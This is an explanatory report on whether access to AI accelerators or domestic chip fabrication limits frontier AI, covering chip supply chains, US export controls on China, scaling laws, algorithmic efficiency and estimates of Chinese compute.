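# Does access to AI chips or domestic chipmaking limit frontier AI? China, the United States and offshore supply chains

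## What hardware does a frontier model need, and what is in dispute?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build them by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised processors called accelerators, or AI chips. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the parts. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the best accelerators and the machines used to make them, on the theory that a country short of chips will fall behind in AI.

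People arguing about that theory often confuse the question of whether a country can get advanced chips with the question of whether it can make them. Knowing what the chips do and how many companies help produce each one helps explain why the answers can differ.

### What an accelerator does

Most of the work inside a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the results. A processor can calculate each entry of the answer without waiting for the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes far sooner than one with a few fast general-purpose units. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had this layout because drawing an image is a similar job. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the "tensor cores", extra circuits that Nvidia, the dominant designer, added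 in 2017. In one tick of the chip's clock, each tensor core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs roughly two quadrillion low-precision operations a second. Other chips are still measured against it, so one with half its arithmetic output counts as half an "H100-equivalent". In AI, "compute" means the total calculation a developer has or uses.

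Much of the dispute over chips is about memory, because a chip must wait for data from memory before it can calculate, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years at the precisions that matter for AI, while memory size and speed took about twice as long to double.

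AI developers use accelerators for three things. The first is training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the software measures the error and slightly adjusts each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce it, and the cycle repeats across a vast body of text. The second is experiments. Researchers test new designs, data and training methods on smaller runs before committing to a large one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to more discoveries about how to use compute well. If that is right, developers short of chips will also make fewer of these discoveries.

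The third use is inference, which means running the trained model to answer users. Epoch AI, a research group, splits this into two stages. In "prefill" the chip reads the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In "decode" it writes the reply piece by piece, repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. A chip can be decent at one stage and poor at the other. A country can also have enough accelerators to train a good model but too few to serve it. The historian Chris Miller notes in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that DeepSeek had to limit access to its R1 model after release, presumably because it lacked inference capacity.

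Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once, partly because fewer would take too long. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas. If a run of that size lasted 100 days, a single GPU would need about 6,800 years to do the same work. A single chip also has too little memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes before counting the other values that training must store, and Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes.

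Engineers split the job across many chips. Each chip computes its share, then exchanges results with the others before moving on, so a slow connection delays them all. Epoch AI notes that as clusters grow, chips spend more of their time idle, waiting for data. To reduce the delay, Nvidia packs 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into one rack, where each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours. Outside the rack, the rate drops to about 100 gigabytes a second.

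Scattering 100,000 accelerators around a country therefore makes them less useful for training than putting them in one building. Harithas builds his CSIS paper on this point, arguing that the national total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the largest American runs, which used about 100,000 GPUs when he wrote. He adds that Chinese developers are reportedly already training across separate data centres, which would reduce the need to put the chips in one place if it works well.

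### From design to server

Nvidia's engineers in the United States design the circuits of a Blackwell GPU with software that turns a plan for billions of transistors into instructions a factory can follow. AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, are the other large designers. Huawei is the leading designer in China, and it has been trying to replace American design software and other American components. None of the four American companies runs the factory that makes its processors.

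A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It starts with a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and prints the circuit onto it with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes and which cost over $100 million each. According to Miller in AI Frontiers, China's main foundry, SMIC, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC uses the previous generation of machines, deep ultraviolet (DUV). It gets finer detail out of them by splitting one pattern across several exposures, like building up a picture from overlaid stencils. This works, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

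Printing is one of many steps in fabrication, the process of turning a wafer into processors. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced process nodes, according to Epoch AI. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres; smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Across chips of every kind, TSMC had 70.4% of foundry revenue at the end of 2025, followed by Samsung of South Korea with 7.1% and then SMIC, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

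A foundry's business depends heavily on its yield, the share of chips that work. Yield falls exponentially as the pieces of silicon, or dies, get bigger, since a single defect can ruin a whole die. If a process leaves one defect per ten square centimetres, about 67% of four-square-centimetre dies will have no defects, compared with about 45% of dies twice that size. AI processors are about as large as dies can get, roughly 8.5 square centimetres, so a high defect rate makes them very costly to produce.

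The memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. The Chinese firm CXMT is only starting to produce it in volume.

The parts are assembled in a step called advanced packaging, where TSMC also leads. Its CoWoS method sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon dense with wiring. A Blackwell has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. The finished accelerator then goes to a server manufacturer, very often a Taiwanese one such as Foxconn or Quanta, which mounts it on a board and builds the rack. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable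 to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Foundries make the processor dies, which do the calculating, about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the four big American chip designers spent 63% of their component budgets on memory, 15% on packaging and 13% on processor dies.

### Which part runs short

Suppose each accelerator needs one processor and four memory stacks, and a country has 1 million processors and 2.4 million stacks. It has enough processors for 1 million accelerators, but only enough memory for 2.4 million ÷ 4 = 600,000. It can therefore build 600,000 accelerators, which leaves 400,000 processors unused.

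If the country got another 100,000 processors, its output would not change. If it got another 100,000 memory stacks instead, it could build 25,000 more accelerators. Memory is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise output most, given the supply of everything else. Once the country has 4 million stacks, processors become the binding constraint, and more memory alone would not raise output.

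Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the main supply constraint on American AI chip designers shifted from packaging to memory. Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the tightest input, and all three suppliers were effectively sold out. Processor dies were less of a constraint because AI used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and chip designers who wanted more could outbid phone makers.

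That cushion has been shrinking. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race, Tightening Advanced Packaging* (2026) described 3-nanometre wafers as scarce by April. The firm also thought the CoWoS shortage had persisted, while Epoch AI saw it easing, so close observers do not fully agree on which component is limiting production at a given time. Any claim that a single component is the chokepoint should therefore specify a date. Epoch AI names memory as the chokepoint for Huawei in 2026.

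The arithmetic above assumes a fixed chip design, but engineers can change the design. Huawei has built one version of its latest chip with slower memory that is easier to get, and intends it for prefill, where slower memory reduces performance least.

The same reasoning applies to a country's whole AI effort, whose inputs include accelerators, electricity, money, data and researchers. Anthropic says China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but lacks compute and the capital to pay for it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that energy limits the United States. Both could be right. But these inputs substitute for one another much more freely than processors and memory do, since a better training method can greatly reduce the number of chips needed, and there is no simple formula for identifying which input is the limit.

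### Getting chips and making chips

Accelerator access is the ability to use advanced accelerators by buying, renting or otherwise obtaining them, wherever they were made. Domestic fabrication capacity is the ability to make them in quantity within the country, and a country can have either without the other.

| | Makes advanced accelerators at home | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Can get them | Taiwan, very nearly (it imports the memory) | The United States, for most of its supply; Malaysia |
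| Cannot get them | A country whose factories have sold all their output abroad | A country with no advanced fabs, under an embargo that works |

The United States, home to the leading AI companies, mostly fits the often overlooked top right box because it designs AI chips and buys them from Asian factories. No country fits the bottom left box exactly, but the memory market provides a close example. Two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean, yet four American chip designers took nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025. A South Korean chip start-up would have had to compete for the remainder like any other buyer.

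China makes some accelerators, has bought others legally, and has obtained more through smugglers. Its companies also use remote access, running their work over a network on chips in someone else's data centre. David Feith of the Hudson Institute stressed in Senate testimony, published as *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that export rules traditionally depend on whether a physical object has crossed a border. No object crosses a border when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia. Senator Tim Scott complained of the same practice in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

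The distinction between access and fabrication matters for policy because export controls affect them differently. A ban on selling finished accelerators reduces access now, while a ban on selling lithography machines doesn't affect this year's access but greatly limits fabrication later.

### The argument and its critics

Set out in steps, the case that China's AI depends on American hardware runs like this:

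1. Frontier capability requires ever more compute.
2. That compute requires advanced accelerators in large numbers.
3. China cannot make enough of them.
4. China cannot get them elsewhere, except from suppliers that the United States can restrict.
5. So China's progress in AI depends on American chips.

The first step relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. Miller says American officials had been following that research closely before they wrote the October 2022 controls. The fourth step depends on allies. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits on chipmaking tools, and Taiwan and South Korea also enforce the rules, though their enforcement has gaps.

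Anthropic makes the fullest recent version of the case, calling compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI and saying that Chinese developers can neither make enough chips nor legally buy them. Feith agrees, and told the Senate that compute is China's "principal chokepoint". Harithas accepts the argument only for the long run. He argues in his CSIS paper that China can assemble a competitive cluster for now from smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips, but won't be able to once a single model needs millions of them.

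Anthropic has to explain why the American lead over the best Chinese models is, by its own estimate, only "several months" or more. It says Chinese labs smuggle chips, use offshore data centres, and practise distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. That may well be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a narrow gap is now as consistent with it as a wide one unless somebody measures these workarounds separately. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants restricted.

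Huang has the opposite interest, since he wants to sell to China, and he rejects nearly every step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that most advances come from better algorithms (against step 1), that older 7-nanometre chips are good enough if you connect more of them and have spare electricity (against step 2), and that China already makes plenty (against step 3). He put Huawei's shipments in the "millions", while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, Huang answered that they are better, which partly concedes step 2.

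Two think tanks dispute the premise about compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that efficiency gains let developers work around weaker hardware, with DeepSeek as the main example. It also argues that smuggling defeats the restrictions, which is an objection to step 4. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) went further in February and judged that scaling had stalled. That judgment now looks wrong. In April Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

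Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, observe that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They take this as proof that denying China chips fails, but the narrowing alone does not show whether China needed few chips or found ways to get them. In AI Frontiers in July 2025, Miller concluded that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed Chinese models. His is the clearest case for assessing domestic chipmaking separately from access to chips.

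The dispute was still unresolved in December 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had responded to this argument in January, saying that China will build that industry regardless, that it will take many years, and that selling chips in the meantime gives it a boost. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has instead emphasized chipmaking equipment.

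These disputes rest on a disagreement about whether there is a number of chips that counts as "enough". Huang spoke on the Dwarkesh Podcast as if there were such a threshold and China had already passed it. Patel replied that he was not claiming any threshold, and that every additional chip helps because it allows a better model or more copies of it running at once. Each view fits some of the uses described above. Training one model takes a minimum number of chips, which a determined government could gather with effort, but experiments and paying customers will use as many as a developer can get.

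## How strongly does frontier capability depend on compute?

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much an extra chip helps. These laws have held up well over a huge range of compute, but they predict loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, which is not the same as usefulness. They are also based on fixed training methods, although those methods keep improving.

### What the scaling laws predict

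A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.8 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely tokens, because e^1.8 ≈ 6. Researchers call this number of tokens the perplexity, and often call the loss "log-perplexity".

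Training compute is easy to approximate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of additions and multiplications (FLOP). Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

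*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that loss in many small models fell along a smooth curve as compute rose over a more than millionfold range. On the fitted curve, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 12% higher loss. The paper advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

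That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that the model and the text should grow about equally. They then built Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and read more than four times as much text. It took about the same compute to train and beat Gopher on nearly every test. Their formula for loss became the standard one:

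L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Suppose one developer can afford 10²⁶ FLOP and a rival can afford a tenth of that. Each picks N and D to minimise L while keeping 6ND within its budget. At the best split αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, since otherwise moving some compute from one to the other would lower the loss. Substituting this back into the formula gives

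L ≈ 1.69 + 1,070/C^0.1535

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 1.911 |
| 10²⁵ | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.845 |
| 10²⁶ | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.799 |
| 10²⁷ | 935 billion | 178 trillion | 1.767 |

The developer with a tenth of the compute ends up with a loss of 1.845 instead of 1.799, a difference of 0.046, or 2.6%. The part of its loss above the floor of 1.69, which is the only part training can remove, is 42% larger. These are long extrapolations, since the fit used models with at most 16 billion parameters. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got somewhat different coefficients, which put the difference at only about 0.03.

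Returns to compute also diminish. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.066. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ lowers it by half as much and uses a hundred times as much extra compute.

### Why a small difference in loss can matter

The 2.6% figure may understate how much chips matter. The best public evidence for this is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a held-out sample of the company's own code, so the numbers are not comparable with those in the table above. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Below 0.8,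 a reduction of a few hundredths therefore seems to improve capability a great deal.

Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki notes that the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and he expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, the returns in the table appear to diminish partly because they are measured in loss rather than intelligence.

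Loss also misses a whole stage of training. After learning to predict text (pretraining), a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as coding problems and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures:

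| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretraining run, had a lower loss than o3 but scored worse. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and many people took this as a sign that scaling was over.

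Reinforcement learning also requires chips, because the model has to generate an enormous number of attempts through inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Developers had found a better use for their compute, at least for a while, but that did not mean they needed less of it.

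### Comparing compute with test scores

It is possible to skip loss altogether and ask how well training compute predicts scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

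ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left-hand side turns a score y into log-odds, because a score can't go above 100% however much compute a model gets. The period effect captures improvements that the whole field shares. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is whatever lets one company regularly get more out of the same compute. The residual is everything specific to one model.

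The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would score 31% with a tenth of the compute. The same reduction in compute raises loss by 2.6%, which seems much less alarming.

The study is best known for finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from comparing the best model in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) with the best in the last (GPT-4.5). Scaling accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Growth in compute alone added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's "secret sauce" added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3.

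The figure that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5's training compute appears too high. OpenAI has not disclosed the real figure, so they relied on an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 4 × 10²⁷. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. A run four times that size would have needed more chips than the company had. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, scaling would contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5 instead of more than all of it, so the conclusion would still hold in a weaker form. It also held when the researchers dropped every model whose compute figure came from the same source.

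Other choices also make compute look more important at the frontier. The analysis excludes reasoning models because the compute they use while answering could not be counted. When ten of them were added back, scaling mattered less at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. Using 0.47, the model that scored 50% would drop to 39% with a tenth of the compute, rather than to 31%.

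Away from the frontier, compute predicts capability much less well. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to get the same performance. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

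Some of that efficiency comes from "teacher models", whose compute is not included in the totals for the models they help train. The study counts this help as "secret sauce", and Microsoft, which did very well on this measure, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Still, a developer with few chips can evidently reach last year's level with little compute, though the study suggests it can't reach this year's that way.

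The evidence since then is less favourable to raw scale. McCandlish, the 2020 paper's other lead author, now at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability. Even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the compute the MIT study assumed, it used four times more than those Claude models, which are far better. Training compute was a good guide to capability until early 2025 but is now a poor one, at least for comparing models from different years.

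### Doing more with the same chips

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a group at MIT. They imply that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in 20 to 27 months without any more chips. If its compute also grew 4.1-fold a year, one estimate of the trend for notable models, it would need only 10 or 11 months. The leader would also improve in the meantime, so the developer would remain behind by a steady interval.

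That calculation assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that the benefit depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, they took a small modern model, undid its improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Using figures from the literature, they estimated that the improvements they could not test added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, that leaves over 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

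Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers supplied a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan's advice supplied another factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

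A developer that cannot scale up could read about the new methods but would gain less from them, so a chip shortage would also deprive it of some of the benefit of everyone else's algorithmic progress. The size of the loss depends on how little compute the developer has. A laboratory that can use 10²⁵ FLOP is already well within the range where transformers perform better, and it should lose only a little of the benefit if it has a tenth of the leader's compute. However, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation spans many factors of ten.

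The same experiments also give good evidence for the opposing view, that progress works the same at every scale. When the researchers compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four kinds of improvement made since 2017, the gain was about the same at every size. The gain from a better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, was also about the same. Several earlier studies had found that new designs shift the curve without changing its slope. A developer with few chips gets the full benefit of improvements like these, and it may be a long time before anyone finds another advance like the transformer.

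People have also made very fast progress in training very small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. This is faster progress than any estimate for the field as a whole. However, the contest rewards tuning everything to one model, target and machine, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that training GPT-2 on eight chips is not frontier pretraining (METR, 2026).

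Patel and Han (2026) ran a fairer test of small-scale progress in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined each year's best public training recipe with each year's best public collection of text, from 2019 to 2025, and trained models at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, which means efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. That is well below the usual estimates for larger models. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it favours Gundlach and colleagues.

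Patel and Han offer an explanation for the low figure for recipes. As training runs get bigger, the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, or memory runs out. Patel and Han argue that most research on model design went into preventing these failures, so its main value was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all. Methods for keeping large training runs stable don't help a developer without a large cluster.

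### The final run is a small part of the bill

So far "compute" has meant the compute for a single training run, but developers use far more than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $5 billion for research and development, and that the final training runs of its released models took only a minority of the $5 billion. Epoch AI found the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest of the research and development compute goes to experiments, trial runs that test whether a design will work at larger scale, generating training data, and models that are never released.

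This experimentation is largely unavoidable because someone has to fit a scaling law before anyone can use it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to correct one recommendation by Kaplan's team. Their results also show the risk of relying only on small experiments. According to later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its models were too small. At that size, the Kaplan and Hoffmann recipes perform about equally well, and the mistake wastes much compute only at larger scales.

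Serving customers takes another large share of compute. Transformer cites an estimate that inference used 44% of OpenAI's. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025 would have tied up around half of the company's GPUs for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". Even the best-supplied laboratories therefore lacked enough chips for their largest plans, and GPT-5's smaller pretraining run seems to reflect that shortage more than a loss of faith in scale.

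A chip shortage mostly limits uses other than the final training run, such as experiments and serving customers. If an H100 sustains a fifth of its peak speed in training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A leader with 100 units of compute might use 5 for its final run, 45 for experiments and 50 for customers. A rival with 10 units could match that final run but would have only 5 units left for everything else, compared with the leader's 95.

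Anthropic tells governments that compute is the most important ingredient in frontier AI, while the company's McCandlish says that algorithms are behind much of the recent progress. Both can be true if finding the algorithms takes a great deal of compute.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's chart of its models' pretraining losses is rare evidence of how fast methods can improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

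Scaling laws predict that gains shrink as compute grows. Despite its extra compute, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by only about 0.03, but later OpenAI models reached 0.76, more than 0.11 above GPT-4.5. More chips alone are very unlikely to explain the larger gain.

The jump may look sharper than it was. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this without ruling it out. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post by gw, gives a mundane explanation that fits the dates. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model, code-named Spud,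 that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had a large stock of compute that it had not been able to use for pretraining, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

OpenAI gives a similar account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. It does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. On either account, the acceleration comes from clearing a backlog, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone. Having watched his models suddenly start solving open problems in mathematics, Pachocki considers it conceivable that a similar burst of advances in pretraining could take over as soon as 2027.

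### Does faster progress make chips matter less?

If everyone learns of a better method at the same time, the poorer developer's loss moves closer to the richer one's, but the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. Suppose a discovery makes training ten times more efficient for both developers in the worked example. The richer one still has ten times more effective compute, but both move one row down the table, and the gap in loss between them shrinks from 0.046 to 0.032. Whether the gap in abilities also shrinks depends on whether Pachocki is right that small differences in loss matter more near the floor.

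Secret methods are worse for the follower, because the leader's advantage in efficiency then multiplies its advantage in chips. Mertens and colleagues found that secret methods played only a small part at the frontier up to March 2025. That part may well have grown since, given that leading laboratories publish less about their methods and Anthropic now believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

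It is harder to tell whether the discoveries themselves require chips, because there is little evidence. The speedrun suggests that a lot of inventive work can be done with very little hardware. Its volunteers worked roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. But many of the methods that matter most at the frontier show their benefits or failures only in large runs, and a developer that can't carry out those runs can't look for them.

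AI is also starting to do AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause, but this research still needs chips, both to run the AI and to run the experiments it proposes. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

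If that finding is right, a laboratory with more accelerators can field more and better researchers as well as run more experiments, and its advantage compounds. Faster algorithmic progress would then probably make the frontier more dependent on chips, while making developers content to be a year or two behind less dependent on them. The size of the frontier's lead would depend on how quickly its methods leak. Microsoft reported a base model with a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, put that in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 releases, so at least one other company has achieved most of the same reduction in loss. But Microsoft has an enormous number of chips and a long partnership with OpenAI, so its result is a poor guide to what a developer with neither could do.

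## How much compute do Chinese developers have, and where does it come from?

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than Microsoft or OpenAI, but still a substantial number. According to public estimates, they had access to about 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2026 and at least 4.6 million by October. The United States had perhaps seven times as much. All of these figures are rough, especially for smuggled chips and overseas rental, both of which matter a great deal for judging export controls.

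### How outsiders count chips

Sellers' financial accounts are the firmest evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some of the chips won't run for weeks or months. The method also counts chips by owner rather than by user. China's total therefore excludes chips that ByteDance uses in a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia, and it also excludes smuggled chips.

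Customs records show where hardware goes, and researchers can compare two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs entries give a value in dollars, so researchers have to guess which chips the money bought.

Other researchers count known data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

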